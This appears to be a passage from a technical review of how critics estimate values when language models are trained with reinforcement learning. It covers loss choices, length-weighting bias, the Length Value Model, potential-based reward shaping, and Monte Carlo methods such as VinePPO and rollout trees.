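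A critic for text can memorise in the same way, since a few dozen tokens are often enough to identify a completion. But AlphaGo's remedy would require the policy to write a whole answer, perhaps 20,000 tokens long, for each target. A critic that reads this answer once can predict a value for every prefix with almost no extra compute, so discarding most of the predictions would save very little. Developers therefore normally keep all the tokens and try to get more independent outcomes in other ways.

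One way is to branch each solution into several endings. For each maths problem, Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected 14 partial solutions from models of four sizes, picked four random points in each, and had a small model write a new ending from each point. This gave 56 outcomes per problem and about 2.5 million in total. Endings from the same solution share much of their text but have separate outcomes, so a critic cannot fit them all just by recognising the shared text.

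How completions are grouped into batches also matters a little. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict how much text remains and compared two ways of filling a batch with the same amount of data. Randomly mixing completions from different prompts consistently gave a lower error on new data than keeping each prompt's completions together. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) reports that PPO can match its normal performance after randomly dropping a large fraction of its recorded steps. This suggests that most steps in an episode are redundant, so training on all of them may help only a little, but that is no reason to drop them when using them takes almost no extra compute.

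### Squared error, cross-entropy and bins

When every outcome is 0 or 1, predicting the value means predicting a probability, and many developers replace squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification:

−R log v − (1 − R) log(1 − v)

Averaged over the completions that continue from s, R becomes V(s), and setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

−V(s)/v + (1 − V(s))/(1 − v) = 0, so v = V(s)

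The best prediction is the same as for squared error. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves this for small critics that read a language model's internal activations, if they are flexible enough to represent the true values.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If the critic predicts 0.99 and the completion fails, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. At a prediction of 0.999, the squared error rises only to 0.998, while the cross-entropy rises to 6.9. Cross-entropy therefore trains the critic much more strongly to distinguish a prefix that fails once in a hundred times from one that fails once in a thousand.

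Some reasonable-looking losses have the wrong minimum. Minimizing the absolute error |v − R|, for example, gives the median outcome, which would be 1 after step A and 0 after step B. This is separate from the theoretical result in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025), which proves that mean absolute error is a better prediction objective than mean squared error for limiting how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The paper recommends using cross-entropy to reduce the mean absolute error, and in its experiments with linear models, algorithms using cross-entropy could outperform those using squared error.

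A third option is to divide the range of possible values into bins and have the critic assign a probability to each. *Start Classifying* (2026) tests a version called HL-Gauss in PPO, with 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1. The target is a narrow bell curve centred on the return, so most of the probability goes to the nearest bins. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the critic's probabilities. The predicted value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the critic's probabilities, so the policy update still receives one number per token. The range extends past 0 and 1 because half of a bell curve centred on either would otherwise fall outside it, and nearly all of the target would end up in a single bin.

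After step A, the ideal prediction puts 80% of the probability around 1 and 20% around 0, rather than forming a single peak at 0.8. The mean of this distribution is 0.8, so this loss also leads to the true value, apart from small rounding effects of the bins.

*Start Classifying* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different critic losses and tested the resulting policies on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem:

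| Critic's loss | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Cross-entropy with two outcomes | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| 101 bins, target in one bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| 101 bins, target split between the two nearest | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| 101 bins, bell curve (HL-Gauss) | 18.7% | 48.1% |

HL-Gauss also beat squared error with another model, Qwen3-4B-Base (17.2% against 15.3%), and on questions that require web-style searches (47.1% against 44.9%). The gain is probably real, but its cause is unclear. One suggested explanation is that a single output always passes its error back to the network along one direction, while 101 outputs can combine many directions. However, the critic that puts the whole target in one bin also has 101 outputs, and it did worst.

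The sharp optimum in the amount of smoothing is also hard to explain. Widening the bell curve from 0.009 to 0.012 lowered average accuracy from 18.7% to 17.0%, which removes more than half of the advantage over squared error. Yet narrowing it to zero amounts to putting the target in one bin. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the sharpness.

Comparing the critics' predictions with the success rates of 256 fresh continuations from the same prefixes gives more direct evidence. The Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 19% lower for HL-Gauss. The difference was largest at prefixes that were more likely to fail than to succeed, which the squared-error critic overrated. *Start Classifying* also stresses that advantages became more balanced. They averaged +0.23 for successes and −0.60 for failures with squared error, compared with +0.46 and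 −0.47 with HL-Gauss. This is weaker evidence, because even a perfect critic can give unbalanced advantages. After step A in the running example, a perfect critic gives +0.2 for a success and −0.8 for a failure.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the policy fixed, which makes the comparison cleaner. They trained the same critic with squared error and with cross-entropy, then checked whether its predictions rose and fell in the right places. Squared error got the direction right 50.5% of the time and cross-entropy 50.7%, both close to chance. A critic that sums a contribution from each token reached 52.7%. For right-or-wrong rewards, cross-entropy is a sensible default and bins add little enough overhead to be worth trying, but no loss can supply information that the targets lack.

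### How weighting changes the target

Training code commonly averages the critic's squared errors either over all the tokens in a batch or within each completion first and then across completions. The second method gives each token a weight of 1/L, where L is the length of its completion. Long and short completions then count equally, which changes what the critic learns.

An appendix to *Length Value Model* explains why. Give each token a weight w_t, so that the loss becomes

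E[ Σ_t w_t ( V_φ(s_t) − G_t )² ]

At a prefix s, setting the derivative with respect to the prediction v to zero gives E[ w (v − G) | s ] = 0, and therefore

v = E[ wG | s ] / E[ w | s ] = V(s) + Cov(w, G | s) / E[ w | s ]

The critic learns a weighted average of the returns, which differs from the true value whenever the weight and the return are correlated among the completions continuing from s. Their covariance is zero if all weights are equal or if the weight depends only on the prefix, because every completion continuing from s then has the same weight. Weights that depend only on the prefix can make the critic's accuracy matter more at some prefixes than at others, but they don't change the correct prediction at any of them. A weight that depends on what comes later, such as the final length, can change the value the critic learns to predict.

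Suppose that half the completions from some prefix have 100 tokens and succeed, while the other half have 400 tokens and fail. The true value is 0.5. With weights of 1/100 and 1/400, each success counts four times as much as each failure, and the critic learns

(0.5 × 1/100 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/400 × 0) / (0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1/400) = 0.8

Equal token weights don't cause the opposite error, even though a failed completion here contributes 400 targets and a successful one only 100. Each completion contributes one target at the prefix in question, whatever its length, and the extra targets from failed completions belong to later prefixes.

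With equal token weights, however, a critic that could not tell any of these prefixes apart would learn to predict 0.2, because 400 of every 500 targets are 0. Real critics fall between that extreme and a perfect critic, so long failures may lower their predictions for early prefixes. Dividing by length would counteract this, but it would give the critic a wrong target, which more data would not correct.

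The wrong target does more harm when an algorithm compares the values of different prefixes than when the critic serves only as a baseline. In a baseline, predicting 0.8 instead of 0.5 leaves the average policy update unchanged but raises the mean squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.34. In a comparison, it can reverse the ranking of two steps. Suppose that step A has a true value of 0.8 and all completions after it have 200 tokens, while step B has a true value of 0.2. After B, the 20% of completions that succeed take 100 tokens, and the failures repeat themselves for 3,200. Weighting by 1/L leaves the value after A at 0.8 but raises the value after B to 0.89, so B is wrongly ranked above A.

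Both the shared-target loss that Hu and colleagues criticise and the loss used in value-guided search have this weighting, because they divide by length. The critic in value-guided search sorts completions into three classes (correct, incorrect and cut off at the length limit) and takes the probability of "correct" as the value. Wang, Zhou and colleagues state that the best possible classifier under their loss gives the expected reward, but because the loss divides by length, this is true only if length and outcome are unrelated among the continuations of each prefix. Completions that hit the limit are the longest and always get a reward of 0, so their low weight pushes the predicted values up. With 256 generations per problem, search guided by the critic still reached an average accuracy of 45.7% on four competitions, compared with 39.7% for majority voting. Picking the best of several partial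 solutions requires a good ranking, and the critic can rank them well even if its probabilities are too high.

A token's weight may depend on the prefix, but not on what follows it. It is therefore safe to weight tokens by their position, the type of problem or the policy's uncertainty about the next token, or to train on a random selection of tokens.

Filtering the data can also break the rule, because leaving out a completion gives it a weight of zero. Dropping all completions cut off at the length limit trains the critic to predict the chance of success among those that finish. Balancing successes and failures has a similar effect. If a fifth of the completions succeed and each success is counted four times, a prefix with a value of 0.2 gets a prediction of 0.5.

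Even removing problems the model never solved biases the estimated success rates slightly upward. Wang, Zhou and colleagues discarded every problem on which all 56 completions had failed, about 10% of the total. A problem with a 1% chance of success on each attempt survives this filter 43% of the time, and when it does, its measured success rate averages 2.3%. The error is small in absolute terms, but it more than doubles the apparent chance of solving the hardest problems.

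Dividing by the number of tokens in the batch still makes each token's weight depend on the length of its completion, because that length is part of the total. In a batch of one completion, it is the same as dividing by the completion's own length. With hundreds of completions per batch the effect is negligible, and dividing by a fixed constant removes it.

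## A worked case: predicting how much text remains

The critic in *Length Value Model* (LenVM) predicts how many tokens of an answer remain. Zhang and colleagues computed its targets by counting tokens, so the returns contain no grading errors. This makes LenVM a clean test of how well a network can learn a value from sampled completions alone.

### Length as a discounted return

Every token earns a reward of −(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. For a completion of L tokens, the return after the first t tokens is a geometric series:

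G_t = −(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(L−t−1)) = −(1 − γ^(L−t))

The return depends only on the number of tokens left, L − t. It always lies between −1 and 0, however long the completion, and a completion with more text left always has a lower return than one with less. It also obeys a one-step recursion,

G_t = −(1 − γ) + γG_{t+1}

so each return is the reward for the next token plus the discounted return after it. Ordinary value functions follow the same kind of rule, and the usual methods for training critics carry over unchanged.

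A correctness score gives every token of a completion the same target, but here the target rises with each token. With γ = 0.999, a 2,000-token completion has a target of −0.865 at the prompt, −0.632 halfway through and −0.095 with 100 tokens left. Each completion still provides only one independent outcome, its final length.

### The network and the discount factor

LenVM is a language model with a small two-layer network on top. For each prefix, this network outputs a number z, and the prediction is −σ(z), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Predictions therefore lie between −1 and 0, the same range as the returns. The loss is the squared error averaged over all tokens in the batch, with equal weights. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from about 1.42 million programming examples, 529,000 chat examples and 103,000 maths problems, and sampled up to 16 completions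 per prompt from a fixed model.

The discount factor determines which lengths the critic can tell apart. They used 0.997 for the Qwen2.5 models and 0.9998 for the Qwen3 models, which write much longer answers:

| Tokens left | Target with γ = 0.997 | Target with γ = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.030 | −0.002 |
| 20 | −0.058 | −0.004 |
| 2,000 | −0.998 | −0.330 |
| 4,000 | −1.000 | −0.551 |

The lower setting can hardly distinguish 2,000 tokens from 4,000, while the higher one squeezes 10 and 20 close together. Zhang and colleagues chose γ so that the 99th-percentile length has a return of −0.99. By that rule, 0.997 suits a 99th percentile of about 1,500 tokens and 0.9998 one of about 23,000. Their measurements fit the table: higher settings predicted better early in a completion and lower settings better near the end. (One passage of the paper explains this by saying that a larger γ compresses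 long lengths more, which is the wrong way round.)

### Why the converted prediction is too short

A single return converts exactly back into tokens:

L − t = log(1 + G_t) / log γ

A critic predicts an average return, though, and converting it to a length does not give the average length. Suppose that 100 or 1,900 tokens remain with equal probability and γ is 0.999. The two returns are −0.095 and −0.851, so a perfect critic predicts −0.473. Converting this to a length gives log(0.527)/log(0.999), or about 640 tokens, although the mean is 1,000.

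This happens because the return flattens out as length grows. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100 raises it by 0.54, but going from 1,000 to 1,900 lowers it by only 0.22, so the short outcome moves the average more than the long one does. Zhang and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that the converted value falls below the mean length whenever the length is uncertain. The size of the error depends on γ. For the same prefix, a perfect critic would give about 330 tokens with γ = 0.997 and about 920 with γ = 0.9998.

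To test predictions made from the prompt alone, Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 completions per prompt, averaged their returns and converted that average into tokens. The largest LenVM, with 32 billion parameters, was off by 9.8% on average for maths, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for general instructions. These are good results for learning the value, but the model's prediction and the converted average are both lower than the mean length. Somebody who wants to reserve memory for a batch of answers would need to correct the predictions upwards.

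A second test used the lengths of individual completions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average error was 26.9% when predicting from the prompt and 15.1% when predicting from partly written answers, compared with 32.6% and 26.7% for predictors designed for this task. Even a perfect critic would make errors, because the same prompt can lead to answers of very different lengths.

### Does the form of the target matter?

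Zhang and colleagues also trained critics to predict the raw number of remaining tokens, that number divided by the maximum length, and its logarithm. Predicting the discounted return gave the lowest average error in tokens throughout training, followed by predicting the logarithm. Raw and normalised lengths did worse, partly because a few completions are extremely long. Dividing by the maximum squeezes the many short lengths into a narrow range near zero.

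The paper attributes the discounted return's advantage over the logarithm to its one-step recursion. This is doubtful, because raw length also obeys a one-step recursion (the tokens left now are one more than the tokens left after the next token), and it did badly. The error measure may also have helped the discounted return. Predicting the median minimises absolute error, and the median usually lies below the mean when a few completions are very long. Converting a predicted discounted return back into a length also gives an estimate below the mean. The comparison is still a good reason to avoid raw lengths as targets, but it is weaker evidence that discounting in particular is responsible for the advantage.

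Other choices mattered less. Mixing completions from different prompts in each batch gave the modest gain described earlier, and the loss curves were nearly identical at three levels of numerical precision.

### Steering the length of an answer

LenVM can control length without changing the policy. At each step, the policy proposes a set of likely next tokens, and LenVM predicts the value of the prefix each would produce. To hit an exact length, the decoding program converts the number of tokens left to reach the target into a return and picks the token whose value is closest to it. To enforce a minimum length, it picks the token with the lowest value, and to enforce a maximum, the one with the highest.

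Zhang and colleagues tested this on LIFEBench-token, their version of a benchmark with 360 tasks in English and Chinese, using target lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens. An answer of exactly the right length scores 100, one 10% too long scores 82, and one 10% too short scores 61. With a LenVM of 1.5 billion parameters, the exact-length score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 30.9 to 64.8, and its average deviation from the target fell from 71% to 44%.

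The unaided model had to judge the length of its own output, while a program counted tokens for the guided one, so much of this gain may come from the counter. Methods that also count tokens give a better comparison. Dynamic Feedback, which pauses the model up to seven times to tell it how much it has written, scored 66.6. LCG, which has the model revise its answer over eight rounds, scored 71.3. Adding LenVM to LCG raised the score to 83.6 and cut the average deviation from 14% to 6%. This is the strongest evidence that LenVM contributes something beyond counting.

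The benchmark score measures only length. The exact-length rule also ignores the probability the policy assigns to each proposed token, so it could pick an awkward word because it leads to the right length. More candidates make the target easier to hit. In a separate test, the score rose from 29.3 with one candidate, which leaves nothing to choose, to 72.1 with 128.

A gentler method keeps the policy's probabilities p(x) and adjusts them:

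p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(κV(x))

Here V(x) is LenVM's prediction after token x, and a larger κ pushes harder towards short answers. Suppose two tokens lead to values of −0.40 and −0.42, which for γ = 0.997 correspond to about 170 and 181 remaining tokens. With κ = 100, the first token becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely relative to the second. (The paper prints this formula with a negative coefficient, which would favour longer text given how it defines the values. The sign here is the one that matches its results.)

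On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this method kept Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at about 63% accuracy with answers averaging roughly 200 tokens. Cutting answers off to reach the same average left about 6%. That baseline is very weak, because it counts every unfinished answer as wrong. Asking the model to solve the problem within a given number of tokens, and enforcing the limit, works far better. Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with a method that simply makes the end-of-answer token more likely:

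| Benchmark | Alternative to LenVM | Accuracy of the alternative | Accuracy with LenVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Length limit in the prompt | 81.0% (198 tokens) | 86.3% (192 tokens) |
| GSM8K | Length limit in the prompt | 86.9% (211 tokens) | 87.9% (207 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | Length limit in the prompt | 39.7% (333 tokens) | 47.5% (317 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | Length limit in the prompt | 48.6% (412 tokens) | 50.8% (397 tokens) |
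| MATH-500 | More likely ending | 28.6% (307 tokens) | 45.6% (306 tokens) |

LenVM does better in every comparison, but its lead over a simple instruction is between 1 and 8 points rather than 57. The results also show that the policy can already write shorter correct solutions, since LenVM only changes how often the policy produces them.

Shorter answers do not necessarily take less time to generate, because running LenVM also takes time. Running it at every step made generation 4.55 times slower. Running it only where the policy was uncertain about the next token, which was about a fifth of the steps, reduced the slowdown to 1.9 times.

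### Comparison with a policy trained to be brief

The alternative to steering a policy is to train it to write less. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, did this with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 only to answers that were both correct and below a target length. Zhang and colleagues compared LenVM with one of the resulting models, which they call ART, on the 2025 AIME. Both approaches started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct:

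| Model | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,595 | 60.0% |
| ART | 5,599 | 51.3% |
| Original with LenVM | 5,611 | 54.2% |
| Original with LenVM, steered harder | 5,422 | 52.9% |
| ART with LenVM, strongest steering | 4,949 | 46.3% |

LenVM's lead of about three points is too small to settle the comparison. All the scores are consistent with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, in which case the lead is seven correct answers out of 240. A bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues reported much better results for what should be the same model. In their test, training cut the average length from about 6,900 tokens to 5,100 and left accuracy unchanged at 60.8%. By those figures, training clearly beats steering. Differences in sampling settings or answer checking might explain the conflict, but neither paper resolves it. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the two approaches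 can work together.

### A separate length objective

Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to use LenVM in reinforcement learning but ran no such training, so both are untested. In the first, brevity becomes part of the goal. The algorithm keeps one critic for the task reward and one for length, and adds their advantages:

A_total = A_task + c · A_length

The constant c sets how much weight brevity gets. Unlike a single penalty at the end of the answer, this method shows which tokens made the answer longer. In the paper's examples, the predicted remaining length tended to jump at words such as "wait" and "try" and drop at "therefore" and "clearly".

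A length value does not measure correctness. An answer may be near its end because the model has solved the problem or because it is about to stop without solving it. Suppose that in the running example step A leads to a careful solution with 1,900 more tokens, and step B to a quick guess with 100. With γ = 0.999, and ignoring the token that the step itself takes, the length advantages are −0.378 for A and +0.378 for B. The task advantages are still +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. With c = 0.5, step A has a total advantage of +0.11, but once c exceeds about 0.8, training favours step B, which usually fails.

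In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained policies to reason more briefly by discounting the correctness reward according to the number of reasoning tokens. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so giving up quickly brings no benefit. They proved that for any finite set of policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the policy with the shortest answers among the most accurate ones. In the example, the discounted reward is about 0.8γ^1900 after A and 0.2γ^100 after B, so A has the higher reward when γ is above roughly 0.9992. In their experiments with GRPO, answers on GSM8K and MATH became substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy.

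Training can succeed or fail depending on how the length incentive treats wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues left out all incorrect completions and contrasted only short correct answers with long correct ones, a 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually stopped reasoning and wrote very short outputs. Training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time also caused a collapse. Both failures occurred with rewards assigned to whole answers, and nothing in LenVM's design would clearly prevent them.

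### Reward shaping with a potential

The second proposal uses LenVM to give feedback during the answer without changing the goal. Adding rewards for apparent progress is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016) describes, in lecture slides, an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. Similarly, a language model that earned a reward whenever the predicted remaining length fell, and lost nothing when it rose, could alternate between "wait" and "therefore" indefinitely.

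Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. They proved that this never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other added reward for transitions is safe in every problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest LenVM's prediction as the potential, with Φ set to 0 at the end of the answer.

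The proof is easiest to follow without discounting. Each prefix's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the first term, −Φ(x). In the running example, with the lengths from before, Φ is −0.473 at the prompt, −0.851 after A and −0.095 after B:

| First step | Shaping reward for the step | Shaping reward for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.378 | +0.851 | +0.473 |
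| B | +0.378 | +0.095 | +0.473 |

Both paths end up with the same bonus, even though step B looks better at first. Under the length objective, by contrast, B keeps its advantage for being short.

The cancellation depends on two conditions. First, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that whatever remains at the end of an episode must not depend on the actions taken, which setting the final potential to zero ensures. A completion that stops at the length limit also needs a final potential of zero. Second, the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the task reward, which for language models is normally 1, even if LenVM was trained with 0.997. If the shaping term used 0.997 but the rewards were summed without discounting, each token would add an extra −0.003Φ to the total. Because Φ is negative, this is a bonus, and over 2,000 tokens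 with an average potential of −0.5 it comes to 3, so the policy would earn more by writing at length than by answering correctly.

Zhang and colleagues recommend freezing LenVM during training because, they argue, the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds even when the potential changes. The disagreement matters little in practice for language models, because the terms cancel as long as the potential stays the same while the algorithm scores a given completion. Updating the potential between batches would therefore be safe.

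The benefit of shaping with LenVM is harder to see. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that shaping leaves the advantage of every action unchanged, and that with full observed returns it amounts to subtracting Φ(s) as a baseline. GRPO with one score per completion would cancel the shaping completely, because all completions of a prompt receive the same bonus. Without any other baseline, shaping could do harm. In the running example, adding 0.473 to every return raises the variance of the gradient estimate for the first step from 0.1025 to about 0.28. Shaping could make a difference while the algorithm relies on a critic that is still inaccurate, but a potential based on length would help then only if length helped predict success.

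According to Klassen's slides, a better potential is the task's own value function. If the potential matched it perfectly, the remaining value would be zero everywhere, leaving little to learn. In a maze where every step has a reward of -1, the negative of the distance to the exit is a good potential because it nearly equals the value. The distance to the end of an answer is not a good potential for a maths problem that rewards only correctness, because it isn't close to the value. *SHAPE* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to the training of reasoning models, using a potential that estimates how promising the reasoning is so far. It accounts for length separately, through a discount that depends on the length of each segment. The method improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

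## Estimating a value by sampling fresh continuations

A completion written once from start to finish gives each of its prefixes a single outcome. Sampling offers a direct way to get more: feed the prompt and the half-written answer back to the policy, let it finish the answer K times, and average the returns:

V̂(s) = (1/K) Σ_k R_k

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random samples. It needs only the policy and a way to score finished answers, not a critic.

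### How accurate the estimate is

Each continuation is a fair sample of what the policy would write from s, so its return is V(s) on average, and so is the mean of K returns. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any K, even 1. If the returns are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds from s with probability p, the variance of the estimate is

Var(V̂) = p(1 − p)/K

The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where nine continuations give a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.17. It falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where a single continuation gives the exact value. For any p in between, halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

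The group baseline is the same estimate made only at the prompt. With a group of 8, RLOO compares each completion's reward with the average reward of the other 7, which has a standard error of √(0.25/7) = 0.19 at p = 0.5. A group of 16 lowers this to 0.13, and reaching 0.05 would take a group of 101.

### Measuring the advantage of one step

In the running example, step A has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If K continuations from each prefix replace the true values, the two variances add:

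0.16/K + 0.25/K = 0.41/K

The usual alternative is to subtract V(x) from the return of a completion that chose A. Even if V(x) is known exactly, the result is either +0.5 or −0.5, with an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.16.

| Estimate of A's advantage | Variance | Right sign | Zero | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return minus exact V(x) | 0.16 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Difference of values, K = 1 | 0.41 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
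| Difference of values, K = 2 | 0.205 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Difference of values, K = 3 | 0.137 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Difference of values, K = 9 | 0.046 | 87% | 8% | 5% |

The difference is noisier than the return with one or two continuations per prefix, and less noisy with three or more. In practice V(x) is not known exactly, and estimating it with a leave-one-out baseline from a group of 8 would raise the variance in the first row to about 0.196, still slightly below the figure for K = 2. These comparisons do not hold compute equal, since K = 3 requires six extra continuations to evaluate a single step.

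### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024; final version 2025) builds a training algorithm on this estimate. The name comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO, an older algorithm. That variant also estimated values from fresh samples, but it needed an environment that could return to intermediate states. Few reinforcement learning environments allow this, but with text it only requires feeding the prefix back into the model.

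VinePPO keeps PPO's policy update and replaces the critic:

1. Split each completion into steps. For GSM8K, the steps are lines. For MATH, they end at line breaks or punctuation outside formulas, and the program tries to divide steps of more than 100 characters further, for instance at an equals sign.
2. At each boundary between steps, sample K = 9 continuations and average their returns.
3. Subtract the value at the start of a step from the value at its end, and give the result to every token in the step as its advantage.
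4. Update the policy on the original completions only, and discard the continuations.

The policy gradient stays unbiased for any number K of sampled continuations. The value estimate at the start of a step does not depend on the tokens in that step, so it acts as an ordinary baseline, and the estimate at the end of the step equals the true value on average.

The advantages of neighbouring steps share a value estimate, so an error in it shifts them in opposite directions. This may have happened in one of the published examples, a simple addition of fractions, where a correct step gets an advantage of −0.3 and the next, equally routine one gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues treat these as real changes in the chance of success at steps that are neither wrong nor insightful. An estimate between the two steps that was too low by chance would produce the same pattern. At a value of 0.7, the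 average of nine continuations has a standard error of 0.15.

The VinePPO experiments used two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Each was fine-tuned on the dataset's own solutions before reinforcement learning on MATH or GSM8K. Each iteration sampled 8 completions of at most 1,024 tokens for each of 64 prompts. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead over PPO was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. VinePPO used settings tuned for PPO, which makes the comparison more convincing.

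Its iterations were slower, but it needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | PPO, time per iteration | VinePPO, time per iteration | Iterations to match PPO | Total time to match PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The smaller model's figures are inconsistent, because nine times fewer iterations, each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut the time by a factor of 1.9 rather than 3.0. The iteration times are averages, so faster early iterations of VinePPO may explain the difference, but the larger model's figures are consistent, and its saving of about 1.5 times is safer to rely on. Dropping the critic also reduced the larger model's memory use by as much as 112 GB.

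In a test with K = 1, 3 and 9 on the smaller model, accuracy rose with K, and training took less time overall because the better updates more than offset the slower iterations. Even K = 1 worked well, despite the variance of 0.41 in the table above. The table compares it with an exact V(x), whereas PPO relied on a critic that evaluated individual steps poorly. The noise also disappears once the outcome is certain. If the policy is sure to succeed, for example, every remaining routine step gets an advantage of exactly 0, and VinePPO leaves it out of the update.

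Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own implementation of VinePPO for their graph-search task and also found that iterations were about five times slower. On small graphs, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, VinePPO converged in fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. On large graphs, which the model never solved, sampling more continuations per prefix did not help.

The number of extra tokens grows quickly with answer length. Continuations from evenly spaced points in an answer of L tokens average L/2 tokens, so n steps with K continuations each add about nKL/2 tokens. With 10 steps and K = 9, that is as much text as 45 more answers. The time per iteration grows by a smaller factor, because the policy never trains on the continuations and the software generates many of them in parallel. But an answer of 20,000 tokens with 200 steps and the same K would need 18 million extra tokens.

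### Longer segments and trees

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, considered VinePPO impractical for long reasoning and looked for ways to sample less, such as estimating values at fewer points. Their method for short answers divides the text into segments and estimates values only where segments meet. A segment ends after every five tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, because the value can hardly change across tokens the policy was nearly certain of. With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, this method was more accurate than VinePPO and took less time to generate text. Segments with two uncertain tokens did only slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse, so estimating a value at every token seems to offer little benefit.

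The method reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO, but much of this gap arose because Guo and colleagues also restricted the policy update to low-probability tokens. The same restriction raised GRPO to 53.6%, so the remaining 3.1 points are a better measure of what the value estimates added.

One method for long answers arranges the samples in a tree so that the policy can train on the continuations too. In the version tested, the policy writes six openings, six extensions of each opening and six endings for each extension, for 216 answers in total. A segment's value is the average of the values below it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings.

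The 36 answers below one opening are not 36 independent samples, because they share six extensions. If six next steps follow a prefix s and each has six endings, the variance of the estimate is

Var(V(s · a))/6 + E[p(1 − p)]/36

where p is the chance of success after step a. For the prompt of the running example this is 0.09/6 + 0.16/36 = 0.019, so the 36 answers are worth about 13 independent ones. They also cost less than 36 separate answers, since the shared text has to be generated only once.

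Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH in this way and compared it with GRPO on MATH-500:

| Length limit in the test | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K tokens | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The lead nearly disappears when the model can write long enough to finish. Training with the tree seems mainly to have helped it reach answers sooner, which fits the researchers' suggestion that more precise credit assignment makes reasoning more efficient.

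*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) better isolates the effect of more accurate value estimates. In one experiment, a larger tree produced 15 completions per question. All 15 were used to estimate values, but the policy trained on a random 8 to keep the amount of training data the same. Pass rates still rose on three benchmarks. *TreeAdv* (2026) reports higher accuracy and shorter answers at a fixed number of completions, but warns that saving time in practice may require careful implementation.

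### Choosing where to branch

When compute allows only a few branches per answer, their placement matters a great deal. Several tree methods branch where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that this rule can misplace branches, because the policy may be very uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same reward and only moderately uncertain between a good step and a bad one.

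*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead looks for places where the model's expected answer changes. After the policy finishes an answer, the program revisits up to 16 line breaks, adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" at each, and reads the next-token probabilities. It then branches just before the passage that changed these probabilities most. Credit still comes from the scores of the sampled continuations, so a badly chosen branch point wastes a branch but doesn't corrupt the estimate.

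To test the idea before training, the researchers estimated the value at up to 128 line breaks per solution, using 16 continuations for each estimate. In one solution to a competition problem, ten branches chosen by the new method covered value changes totalling 1.56, compared with 0.44 for ten chosen by uncertainty. The researchers count a change of at least 0.25 as a turning point, but even if the true value stayed at 0.5, two such estimates would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Some of the eight turning points in this solution may therefore be sampling noise.

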